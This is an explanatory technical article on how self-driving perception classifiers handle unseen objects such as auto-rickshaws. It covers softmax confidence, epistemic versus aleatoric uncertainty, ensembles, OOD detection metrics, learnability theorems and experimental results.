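# Unseen objects and uncertainty in self-driving perception

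## What an unseen object is to a driving classifier

A self-driving car's perception software learns from labelled examples to sort the things around the car into a fixed list of types, such as cars, trucks and pedestrians. An unseen object is one of a kind that had no examples in the training data. In principle, it should produce high epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and adding examples of it to the training data should reduce that uncertainty. Whether either happens in a working vehicle depends on how each stage of the software handles the object.

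Suppose a self-driving car is waiting behind an auto-rickshaw, the three-wheeled taxi of South Asian cities, and its classifier has learned only three classes: car, truck and motorcycle. Real class lists are longer, but they can still omit the auto-rickshaw. *BMD-45* (2026), an Indian dataset of traffic-camera images, lists the auto-rickshaw among the classes that distinguish it from Western-centric benchmarks.

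### From the sensors to the brakes

The system first receives raw measurements of the taxi. Cameras record its colour and outline, and a lidar (a laser scanner) or radar, if the car has one, detects something solid a few metres ahead. None of these measurements depends on a list of classes. A detector then draws a box around each object it finds, and a classifier gives each box a label and a confidence; in many systems one network does both. A tracker links the boxes across frames to estimate each object's speed and direction. Prediction software uses the track to estimate where the object will go, often taking the label into account because a motorcycle, unlike a truck, may move between lanes. The planner then chooses a path and speed based on these predictions.

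Each stage uses the previous stage's output, so errors in perception can spread to planning and control, as Hammam (2026) warns in *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving*. If a taxi is labeled a motorcycle, the system predicts a motorcycle's path for it. If the detector misses the taxi, the system doesn't track it or predict its path, and the planner treats that stretch of road as empty unless a separate check on the lidar or radar measurements catches the obstacle. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) describes deployed systems as relying on redundant sensors and cautious fallbacks, such as an emergency stop, instead of explicitly handling unknown objects in perception.

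### Softmax and the closed list

Much of the trouble comes from the classifier's last step. For each class *c* the network computes a raw score *z*, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The sum runs over every class on the list. If the taxi gets scores of 2 for car, 0 for truck and 1 for motorcycle, softmax converts them to 66.5% car, 9% truck and 24.5% motorcycle. There is no share for "none of these", so the three shares add up to 100% whatever is in front of the camera, and the largest share (the softmax confidence) can never fall below a third.

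The formula also discards information. Subtracting 10 from every score gives the taxi −8, −10 and −9 but leaves the percentages unchanged, because only the gaps between the scores matter. An object that scores poorly on all three classes can therefore get the same 66.5% as one that scores well on them. Some methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs use the raw scores instead. The exponentials also turn small leads into large ones. Raising the car score from 2 to 5, with the others unchanged, increases the car share to nearly 98%.

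Hammam compared the two cases on handwritten digits, calculating a softmax network's certainty from how evenly it spread its probabilities. Average certainty was 98.1% on inputs the network classified correctly, 73.2% on known digits it got wrong and 69.8% on classes missing from its training data. Certainty on unseen classes was therefore about the same as on misclassified known digits, and still far from complete uncertainty.

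One repair is to add a fourth class called "other", and *BMD-45* has such a class for unclassified vehicles. The network learns this class from the examples annotators put in it, so it has no particular reason to place a vehicle there that resembles none of them. Another repair keeps the existing classes and adds a detector for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are drawn from a different distribution than the training data. The detector flags an input as unfamiliar when a score computed from the model passes a threshold. In *DriveOSS* (2026), a driving benchmark on 3D point clouds, each point keeps one of 19 known labels unless its anomaly score exceeds the threshold, in which case it moves to an outlier class. *DriveOSS* sets the threshold on validation data and holds it fixed for the test. This makes "none of these" a possible output, but it comes from outside the softmax and is only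 as good as the anomaly score. According to *Beyond Known Objects*, most deployed object detectors have no explicit mechanism of this sort.

### What can come out when the taxi goes in

A classifier may give an unseen object the wrong label with high confidence, such as "car" at 98%. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) gives the example of a detector that learned horses but not zebras and may report a zebra as a horse. The planner can't distinguish such an error from a correct label from the output alone. The harm depends on the label. Labeling a slow taxi "car" might work tolerably well, since the planner will brake for a car anyway, but labeling it "motorcycle" makes a worse prediction of where it will go next more likely.

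The classifier may instead spread its probability, say 40% car, 25% truck and 35% motorcycle. This output is preferable because a system that receives it can slow down or leave more room, which is how Hammam intends such estimates to be used. But the estimate may be discarded first. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) explains that an object detector typically produces around a thousand candidate boxes per image and discards those below a confidence threshold. Engineers usually choose the threshold that gives the best results on the known classes, so unseen objects play no part in setting it. If the threshold is 50%, the detector discards the taxi, whose highest class probability is 40%, and the system never receives the uncertain estimate.

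Training can also lead more directly to the remaining failure, no detection at all, because a detector learns to find objects of the listed classes and ignore the rest of the picture. If the training images had contained unlabeled auto-rickshaws, the detector would have learned to ignore auto-rickshaws.

Montoya and colleagues measured how often detectors miss things in this way. They took detectors trained on BDD100k, a collection of street scenes, and ran them on general photographs of other subjects. For one pairing of detector and photo collection, 59% of the images produced not a single box above the threshold. They also sorted unseen objects by their resemblance to the training classes. Objects close to a known class were easier to find but more often took that class's label, and distant ones mostly went missing. On average the methods correctly identified about 14% of the near objects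 and between 3% and 9% of the most distant ones. (The near and the most distant groups come from detectors with different training sets, which muddies the comparison somewhat.)

These percentages don't transfer to traffic, since the test photographs were not road scenes, and a lower threshold would have let more candidates through. The pattern is probably still relevant to the taxi. It looks much like a small car, so it seems more likely to get a wrong label than a wardrobe lying in the lane.

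A passenger can't easily tell which failure has occurred, or whether any has. In August 2026, a clip of a Tesla's touchscreen crowded with motorcycles, cars, trucks and pedestrians in Gurugram traffic drew over 12 million views and many jokes. NDTV's *Tesla Faces 'Desi Reality Check', Vehicle Detection Struggles In Gurugram Traffic* cautions that the crowded display alone does not establish a malfunction. Such a display also doesn't reveal the list of classes the system uses.

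### New kinds, odd poses and bad weather

Researchers call the appearance of a new kind of object semantic shift, and the appearance of a known kind under changed conditions covariate shift. An auto-rickshaw is a semantic shift for the three-class system because it belongs to none of the classes. An overturned truck is a covariate shift because "truck" is still the right answer, even if every truck in the training data was upright. A truck in fog is also a covariate shift, and the object itself has changed even less. Any of the three may be out-of-distribution (OOD), so the term covers much more than unseen objects.

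This difference determines the best output. For the overturned truck, the system should still return "truck", and a flag saying "unfamiliar" is second best. For the taxi, every label on the list is wrong, so the flag is the best available result. A benchmark that rewards flagging everything strange will score these cases alike, although a driver would want a different output for each. The driving literature uses terms more loosely. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) notes that "corner case", the field's common name for a rare event, has no clear definition.

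The two shifts also occur together on real roads. An early example, *Embedded CNN based vehicle classification and counting in non-laned road traffic* (2019), fine-tuned a network on KITTI, a German street dataset, and ran it on video from Delhi. Its mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 100% for finding and naming objects, was 0.01%. Fine-tuning on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday objects, instead of KITTI gave 0.58%. Auto-rickshaws were absent from the training data, which is semantic shift. Delhi's trucks and buses looked different from those in the datasets, and vehicles hid one another more because they didn't keep to lanes, which are both covariate shift. It isn't possible to tell from the overall scores how much each shift contributed to the errors.

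Whether an object counts as unseen depends partly on how the classes are defined. *BadODD* (2024), a Bangladeshi driving dataset, defines its classes by features such as number of wheels, power source and size, because a list of vehicle names would need a new entry for every new vehicle. A newly launched electric three-wheeler would therefore already have a class. However, the network learns from images, and having a class for the vehicle does not add images that look like it to the training data.

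### Ignorance and the reported number

The three-class system was never trained on auto-rickshaws. This gap creates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input itself. For example, two distant points of light on a dark road may be the headlamps of a car or of two motorcycles side by side. More pictures like this wouldn't help the system tell which, because the picture doesn't contain the answer. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review from Bosch Car Multimedia, lists sensor noise, distance, rain, fog and objects that block the view among the causes of aleatoric uncertainty. It attributes epistemic uncertainty to training data that doesn't sufficiently cover the conditions in which the car operates.

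Fog can cause both kinds of uncertainty at once. It hides detail that more training can't restore. If the training pictures all showed clear days, fog is also unfamiliar, and adding foggy pictures would help with the unfamiliarity.

Authors use the word "aleatoric" in two senses that the Bosch review calls incompatible. Aleatoric uncertainty can mean the noise that would remain even with the best possible model, or the share of uncertainty that a particular model treats as irreducible, which varies between models. Some papers define the first and then compute the second. The standard formula for splitting total uncertainty into its two parts yields the second, because it uses the model's own probabilities.

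The uncertainty a model reports can similarly differ from its actual ignorance. A classifier trained without auto-rickshaws is ignorant of them even if it labels one "98% car", which reports almost no uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes deep networks as tending to be overconfident on unseen data and underconfident on noisy data, so the reported uncertainty can be too low or too high. If the detector misses a taxi, the model reports no uncertainty for it, because there is no box to attach a number to.

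Calibration, the usual test of whether confidence can be trusted, does little to reveal overconfidence on unseen objects. When a calibrated classifier gives "car" a confidence of 80%, it is right 80% of the time, averaged over the objects used in the test. If those objects included no auto-rickshaws, the classifier can pass the test and still return 98% confidence for one.

### Scoring a detector of unseen objects

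Two measures are the most common in experiments on OOD detectors, and a small example shows how they work. A detector gives every object a strangeness score. Twenty known objects score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. Five unseen objects score 2.5, 25, 30, 35 and 40. The one at 2.5 is a taxi that looks very much like a car.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random unseen object scores as stranger than a random known one. The example has five unseen objects and twenty known ones, which form 100 pairs. Four of the unseen objects outscore all twenty known ones, and the taxi outscores only two, so 82 pairs are in the right order. The AUROC is therefore 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a moving car needs one.

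FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, does fix a threshold, but papers differ on which group counts as the positives. Montoya and colleagues choose the threshold so that 95% of known samples pass as known, and the error rate is the share of unseen objects that also pass. In the example, the cut-off then lies just above 19 and the detector accepts one of the five unseen objects as known, an error rate of 20%. Other papers, particularly on road scenes where the detector scores each pixel, treat the unseen pixels as the positives. They set the threshold to catch 95% of those and count the known pixels falsely flagged. With five unseen objects, catching 95% means catching all five, so the cut-off drops to 2.5 and the detector flags 18 of the 20 known objects, an error rate of 90%.

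The scores are identical in both cases, and one car-like taxi accounts for most of the difference. Detectors with an FPR@95 of 20% in one paper and 90% in another may be equally good, so the figure means little unless the reader knows what was counted.

When these measures are calculated from an object detector's boxes, they exclude objects that never got a box. Montoya and colleagues point out that in the case where 59% of images produced no detections, the AUROC and FPR@95 were based on the other 40% or so. Adding a hundred missed taxis to the example above would leave its AUROC at 0.82. Montoya and colleagues recommend also reporting the recall of unknown objects, the share of all labelled unseen objects that the system finds and marks as unknown. With the hundred missed taxis included, even a detector that flagged all five of the others would have a recall below 5%.

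## Theory of uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector needs a score for how unfamiliar an input is, and epistemic uncertainty is the natural candidate. If this uncertainty were high for every kind of object missing from the model's training data and low for the rest, a threshold on it would flag the auto-rickshaw. The usual way to estimate it is to run several models on the same image and measure how much they disagree.

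### Splitting the total

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. For class probabilities $p_c$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

and the natural logarithm gives the answer in units called nats. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With three classes it is highest at a third each, where it equals ln 3, or 1.099 nats.

Now take an ensemble of *M* models trained separately on the same task, where member *m* outputs the probabilities $p_m$ and $\bar p$ is their average. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

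$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average of the members' entropies. The remainder, *I*, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which measures how much the label depends on which member one picks. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when all members output the same probabilities.

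Suppose three members look at the taxi, with car, truck and motorcycle as the only classes.

| What the members output | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gives 90% to a different class and 5% to the other two | 1.099 | 0.394 | 0.704 |
| All give 90% to "car" and 5% to the other two | 0.394 | 0.394 | 0 |
| All give one third to each class | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 |

(The parts of 1.099 fall 0.001 short of it because of rounding.)

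Consider an ensemble of three members, none of them trained on auto-rickshaws, that is shown one. If the members pick different classes, epistemic uncertainty is high, as it is supposed to be for an unseen object. If they all make the same confident prediction of "car", the formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty, even though the object is just as unfamiliar. If they all spread their probability evenly across the classes, total uncertainty is at its maximum, but the epistemic part is again zero. In this last case, a detector that used total uncertainty would flag the auto-rickshaw, while one that used only the epistemic part would miss it.

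The argument for using the epistemic part anyway is that total uncertainty also rises for known objects that are hard to make out, such as the two lights on a dark road. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner (2025) make this argument for lidar scans of streets in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs*. In their view, total uncertainty reliably indicates an unseen object only where aleatoric uncertainty is negligible, which it rarely is.

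### Why the members should disagree

The theoretical reason to expect disagreement comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian model doesn't settle on one set of parameters θ. It starts with a prior, a weighting of all possible settings, and the training data *D* then change the weights:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

The result is called the posterior. The model's prediction is an average over the posterior, and the ensemble members in the formula above stand for draws from it.

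Training data lower the weight of settings that fit them badly. If two settings fit all the cars, trucks and motorcycles equally well, they keep the relative weight the prior gave them, even if one labels the taxi "car" and the other "motorcycle". So the posterior should contain plenty of disagreement about the taxi, as long as the prior contained settings that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere.

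How much that condition matters is easiest to see in a Gaussian process, a model that puts its prior directly on functions. A common choice is to assume that the function's values at two inputs a distance *d* apart have correlation $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades. Let the variance be 1 everywhere before training. After one exact observation, the variance at distance *d* from it is

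$$1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$$

This comes to 0.01 at a tenth of a length scale from the data, 0.63 at one length scale and 0.98 at two, where the model is almost as uncertain as it was before it had any data.

A Gaussian process becomes more uncertain far from its training data only because its prior treats distant inputs as nearly unrelated. If the prior instead allows only straight lines, many observations fix the slope, and the model extrapolates confidently to regions where it has no data. The designer also has to choose how to measure distance and the length scale over which inputs count as related. If distance is measured pixel by pixel, a taxi in sunlight may be further from the same taxi in shade than from a different car in sunlight.

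Engineers normally place a neural network's prior on its weights, but it is hard to work out how a prior on millions of weights will make the outputs vary on unfamiliar pictures. The exact posterior also takes too much computation, so they use approximations. Monte Carlo dropout uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. It keeps dropout on after training and runs the same picture through several times, so each run uses a slightly different network. A deep ensemble consists of networks trained independently from different random starting weights, so it requires several training runs.

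Nothing in either method makes the members disagree about an unseen object. They learn from the same pictures with the same list of classes, and usually share a design. If windscreens and headlamps distinguish cars from motorcycles in the training data, every member is likely to learn to use them. The taxi has both, so the members may all classify it as a car.

### Confidence far from the data

Researchers have separately studied how a single network behaves as its input moves further and further from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the softmax confidence of a very common type of network tends to 100% as this distance grows.

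The proof applies to any network whose only nonlinear parts are rectified linear units (ReLUs) and similar simple functions. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

1. For a given input, some ReLUs pass their number through and the others output zero. While that pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so the score for class *k* has the form $z_k = v_k \cdot x + a_k$. The number of patterns is finite. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own *v* and *a*.
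2. Take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number *t*, which moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that has left one can't enter it again. Since there are only finitely many, the line must at some point enter a region that it never leaves.
3. In that last region the score is $t\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$. The lead of the top class over any other class grows in proportion to *t*.
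4. Softmax depends only on these leads. Writing *m* for the top class,

$$p_m = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne m} e^{-[\,t\,(v_m - v_j)\cdot x \,+\, a_m - a_j\,]}}$$

and every term in the sum shrinks to zero as *t* grows, which leaves a probability of 1.

The taxi with scores of 2, 0 and 1 started with a 66.5% probability of "car". If its input already lay in its last region and the constants *a* were zero, doubling the input would raise that probability to 86.7%, and multiplying the input by five would raise it to 99.3%.

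The theorem requires that no two classes have the same *v* in the last region, and it doesn't cover the rare directions in which two classes tie. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would give two classes the same *v*. They point out that dividing all the scores by a constant, a standard way to soften overconfident outputs, doesn't help, because the top class's lead over the others still grows without limit.

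Far enough from the training data, each member of an ensemble is almost certain of one class, so the aleatoric part of the formula goes to zero and any remaining uncertainty is epistemic. Some remains only if the members are certain of different classes.

The result has limited bearing on photographs because pixel values are bounded. To test how much scaling is needed, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on small colour photographs, which takes most of the images outside the valid range. When they forced the enlarged images back into that range, each ordinary network still gave at least 98.7% of them a confidence above 95%. Training the networks to give low confidence on noise cut that share to between 0% and 50%,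 although multiplying the input far enough still produced 99.9% confidence.

A photograph of an auto-rickshaw has the same range of pixel values as a photograph of a car, so it isn't "far away" in the sense of the theorem, which therefore can't be used to predict a network's output for it. The theorem does show that a network's confidence doesn't automatically fall as inputs become stranger.

### More data on known classes

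Bayesian averaging can limit this overconfidence, but only while the posterior is wide. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base their objection to epistemic uncertainty on this point in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. As a model sees more examples of its known classes, the posterior contracts around a single setting of the parameters. With unlimited data, only that setting is left, so the average prediction is the same as that one member's prediction. The two entropies in the formula are then equal, and the mutual information is zero for every possible input, including the taxi. Low epistemic uncertainty therefore does not show that an object is familiar.

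Suppose a model with only two classes, car and motorcycle, gives the auto-rickshaw an average lead of 2 for "car", which on its own means 88% confidence. If the posterior spreads that lead with a standard deviation of 2, averaging over the spread lowers the confidence to about 78%. In a simple model, the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data. Training on a hundred times as many cars and motorcycles therefore reduces it to 0.2 and returns the averaged confidence to 88%, even though the added data contains no auto-rickshaws.

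Li and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and kept its features, the numbers that its last layer turns into class scores. They trained a new last layer on these features to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart, and estimated the posterior over that layer's weights with a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the best weights. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary network with one fixed set of weights.

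The experiment treats only the last layer as uncertain, so it doesn't show how quickly the same thing would happen in an ensemble of whole networks. The argument in the limit also assumes that the known data determine every parameter, which isn't always true. If the taxi has a feature that is zero for every known vehicle, no number of cars will determine the weight on that feature, and members can keep disagreeing about it. Large networks have many weights that the data determine only loosely. Only measurements can show how much this makes members disagree about a real unseen object.

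The formula estimates uncertainty about which label on the list is right, and a defender could argue that it does this as designed. After a million cars, there may be little left to learn about how this model should divide its probability among three labels. Li and colleagues' main complaint is that the formula leaves out a different quantity, the uncertainty about whether the object belongs to any of the classes. In another of their examples, a small network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks, with confidences that overlapped entirely with those for real trucks.

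A fall in reported epistemic uncertainty after a round of data collection is weak evidence that the new data filled the right gap. Adding pictures of auto-rickshaws can lower the reported uncertainty because the model has learned what they look like, but adding more pictures of cars can lower it too. This complicates the claim that more data remove epistemic uncertainty.

### Building distance into the model

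One response is to stop hoping that disagreement will grow with distance from the data and to design the model so that uncertainty must. Hein and colleagues proved that an older design, the radial basis function (RBF) network, has this property. Its score for class *k* is a sum over the training examples $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Each training example contributes less to the scores the further it is from the input. Far from all of them, every score is close to zero, so softmax gives each of *K* classes a probability of about 1/*K*. The theorem specifies how far the input must be. For example, with three classes, γ = 1 and a maximum total difference of 10 between the weights of any two classes, an input at least 2.42 units from the nearest training example gets a probability between 32.3% and 34.4% for every class. Hein and colleagues called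 obtaining a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

One well-known attempt, SNGP (the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink the differences between inputs, so that inputs that differ a lot also have different features. It then replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance rises with distance from the training examples, as worked out above. In a related method, Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner describe the features of each known class with a mixture of bell curves, draw 20 versions of the curves from a posterior, and measure how often the versions give different classes.

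Measuring distance from the training data partly answers the contraction argument. Adding a million cars to the training set leaves the taxi about as far from its nearest neighbour as before, unless some of those cars look like the taxi.

It doesn't settle which differences should count as distance. Training doesn't push a classifier to learn features that its task doesn't need. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. A detector based on distance in those features scored an AUROC of 0.537, hardly better than guessing. The taxi's features could similarly overlap with those of cars if "small vehicle with a windscreen" is all that a network needs to recognise a car.

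That network had none of SNGP's constraints, which are meant to keep the model from representing distinct inputs as nearly identical, so the result doesn't refute SNGP. But a model that preserves every difference between inputs also preserves differences in lighting, weather and camera angle. A known truck in fog may then be further from the training data than an unseen auto-rickshaw on a clear day. To avoid this, the model would have to give more weight to the differences that separate unseen objects from known ones. Li and colleagues found that the best features for detecting one collection of unseen images made detection worse on other collections, and a designer doesn't know in advance which unseen objects a car will encounter.

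The same difficulty affects methods that estimate how common an input is among the known data and flag the rare ones. Li and colleagues give an example with a single measurement, in which known objects follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unseen objects follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The perfect model of the known data is the curve centred on 0. Under this model, −2 and +2 are equally rare, although nearly everything at −2 is a known object, and the AUROC is 0.855. A badly wrong model centred far to the left has a higher AUROC, 0.921, because it ranks larger values as rarer. Choosing the second model requires knowing which side the unseen objects lie on, and the known data don't contain that information.

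### What known data alone can teach

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied whether a better algorithm could remove the need for assumptions about unseen objects. They used the framework that theorists use for ordinary classification. An algorithm receives only examples of known objects and must produce a rule that classifies those objects and marks everything else as unknown. The task is learnable if the rule's expected error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of known and unseen objects under consideration.

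With no restriction on those combinations, the task isn't learnable, because known and unseen objects can look the same. Suppose that the training data contain cars but no taxis, and that 10% of car pictures and 20% of taxi pictures are taken from behind at dusk and can't be told apart. All other pictures are easy to classify. A rule can accept all the ambiguous pictures as known or flag them all as unseen. If one vehicle in ten is a taxi, accepting causes errors on 2% of all vehicles and flagging on 9%. If half the vehicles are taxis, accepting causes errors on 10% and flagging on 5%. Flagging becomes the better choice once taxis make up more than a third of the traffic. The algorithm can't learn that share from training data without taxis, so whichever rule it chooses will be the wrong one for some roads.

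Fang and colleagues prove that the task can remain unlearnable even when no picture could show both a known and an unseen object. Their theorem applies to families of rules with limited flexibility, which normally include neural networks of a fixed size. For the fully connected networks they analyse, the task becomes learnable under these conditions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this requirement because they have a finite number of pixels and pixel values, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee helps little in practice.

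In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) also prove corresponding impossibility results for AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on how common unseen objects are.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability to test whether the earlier negative results would still hold. Instead of requiring one sample size that works for every combination, they let the algorithm take as many examples as it needs. They found that a lack of overlap between known and unseen objects is still not enough when the flexibility of the rules is unlimited, which disproves a conjecture from the earlier work. This is because any finite set of examples leaves gaps. A gap may contain known objects that haven't come up yet or unseen ones, and both possibilities fit the data.

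A margin between known and unseen objects makes the task learnable. For example, if vehicles differ only in length and every unseen kind differs from every known one by more than half a metre, a rule can accept any length within half a metre of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unseen vehicle, and it raises fewer false alarms as the examples fill in the known range. If the shortest car in training is 3.6 metres long, the rule flags a 2.6-metre auto-rickshaw. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the general version of this rule works, and that knowing a limit on the spread of the known objects is enough to set the sample size in advance. They also obtain positive results without a margin if the distribution of either the known or the unseen objects is smooth enough.

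The algorithm has to assume the margin, though, because the known data can't confirm it. An unfamiliar vehicle 3.9 metres long would violate the half-metre assumption, and the rule would accept it without warning. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that margins tend to appear in the features of a suitably trained network, which might explain why detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks. But a trained network's features had no margin in the example of the overlapping dogs and cats. Similarly, according to Fang and colleagues, detection is learnable under suitable conditions when unseen images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style, but may not be when they resemble them. The taxi is one of the harder cases because it shares its roads, cameras and lighting with the cars.

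These worst-case theorems show that no algorithm can have a guarantee that holds for all unseen objects, but a particular detector could still catch nearly every auto-rickshaw in Delhi.

### Disputes over the two-way split

Some of the disagreement about epistemic uncertainty concerns the split between it and aleatoric uncertainty. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner argue that neither part is defined for an unseen object. On their account, aleatoric uncertainty describes how often each label occurs among known inputs that look like the current one. If no known input looks like it, there is no such frequency, so the mutual information, which is the total minus the aleatoric part, is also undefined. They conclude that users of ensembles and dropout can use only the total and should treat it as an upper bound on the epistemic part.

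The claim holds if "aleatoric" means the noise that remains even with the best possible model. But the formula uses the members' own probabilities, so it always gives a value. For the taxi, the three members in the table produce an aleatoric value of 0.394, which doesn't measure any noise in the world.

Their own measure avoids the subtraction by counting votes, but it can give high epistemic uncertainty for a known object that is merely ambiguous, which is a problem the split was meant to solve. Suppose three members each give 36% to a different class and 32% to each of the other two. Each class gets one vote, so the entropy of the votes is at its maximum of 1.099, but the mutual information is only 0.002 because the members output almost the same probabilities.

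Papers also differ in which uncertainty they call epistemic and which they call aleatoric. In *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) classify distance from the known data as epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of a single network's softmax as aleatoric. On an artificial dataset with two crescent-shaped known classes and three clusters of unseen points, one distance measure detected only the cluster far from the known data, while softmax detected only points near the boundary between the classes. Kaur and colleagues call the uncertainty near the boundary aleatoric, but if those points are a new kind of object, training on labelled examples of them would reduce it, which makes it epistemic by the usual definition. The same problem arises with distant objects. An RBF network assigns such an object a probability of one third for each class, and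 the entropy formula, applied to that one network, classifies all of the resulting uncertainty as aleatoric.

Kaur and colleagues recommend flagging an input when either kind of measure is high, whatever the two kinds are called. On the crescents, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known points, one such pair of measures flagged 63% of the unseen points, another flagged 96%, and all four measures together flagged over 99%.

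## Experiments on image classifiers

Most tests of whether uncertainty rises on unseen objects use photographs, which researchers can easily divide into known and unseen classes. They train a classifier on the known classes, then compare its uncertainty on pictures from the two groups. Early results were encouraging.

### Softmax confidence as a baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested one of the simplest OOD detectors, which flags an input when the softmax confidence is low. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection", and new detectors still have to beat their baseline.

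A network was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and then shown pictures from a collection of 397 kinds of scene. Its uncertainty separated the scenes from the CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.95, and a similar network with a hundred known classes reached 0.91. Uncertainty was higher on the scenes even though neither network had been trained to be unsure about them.

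The ten-class network's average confidence on scenes was still 72%, although it had no class for them. Detection worked only because its confidence on known pictures was usually even higher. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise and 92% on printed letters, yet detection reached AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.85 respectively. A planner that treated these percentages as the probability of being correct would trust labels that could not be right. The confidence is useful only when compared with the same network's confidence on known objects.

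Scenes and noise are also easy cases. The study's closest equivalent to an auto-rickshaw among cars was a text experiment. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 of 20 newsgroup subjects and tested it on the other five, which gave an AUROC of 0.75. Two similar experiments on news stories gave 0.92 and 0.95, so withheld classes from the same source are not always hard to detect.

### Epistemic uncertainty and the amount of data

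Softmax confidence mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017) measured them separately in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, using Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs per image to estimate epistemic uncertainty. One model labelled every pixel of street scenes from CamVid (367 training images, 11 classes). Another estimated the distance to what each pixel showed in outdoor photographs from Make3D (400 training images). They trained each model on a quarter, half and all of its training data, and tested it on new images from the same dataset. They also tested the quarter-data and full-data models on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes not used in training.

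The table gives the average epistemic variance. The figures for distances and labels are on different scales, and those for labels are in thousandths.

| Share of training data | Distances, outdoors | Distances, indoors | Labels, streets | Labels, indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 7.73 | 15.0 | 1.96 | 10.9 |
| Half | 4.38 | not tested | 1.66 | not tested |
| All | 2.78 | 4.87 | 1.36 | 11.8 |

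Epistemic uncertainty fell on familiar kinds of images as the training data grew, and it was always higher on indoor images. Both results match the theory's predictions. The aleatoric variance of the distance estimates hardly changed, staying between 0.49 and 0.52 on outdoor images.

The distance model's results in the indoor column are less reassuring. As the contraction argument in the theory section predicts, quadrupling the outdoor data cut the model's uncertainty about rooms by two thirds, although none of the added photographs came from the indoor collection. With a quarter of the data, a threshold of 8 would have separated the average uncertainty for outdoor scenes (7.73) from the average for rooms (15.0), but with all the data the average for rooms falls well below 8. The labelling model's uncertainty about rooms instead rose slightly with more street data, and went from less than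 six times its uncertainty about streets to almost nine times. Kendall and Gal conclude that more data can explain away epistemic uncertainty, but not for out-of-distribution inputs. Their labelling results fit that conclusion better than their distance results do.

They also conclude that aleatoric uncertainty, the supposedly irreducible part, doesn't increase on unfamiliar data. This is true for distances but not for labels, where the full-data model's aleatoric entropy rose from 0.111 on streets to 0.264 indoors.

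Kendall and Gal tested both models on a whole collection of unfamiliar indoor images and averaged the figures over all its pixels. Because a bedroom differs from a street in nearly every way, these averages can't establish whether the variance would rise over the few pixels of a single auto-rickshaw on an otherwise familiar street. In a separate indoor experiment, they do show one photograph with higher uncertainty around people, who were rare in the training set. Adding indoor images to both models' training data would have tested directly whether examples of the unfamiliar thing remove the uncertainty about it, but they did not do this.

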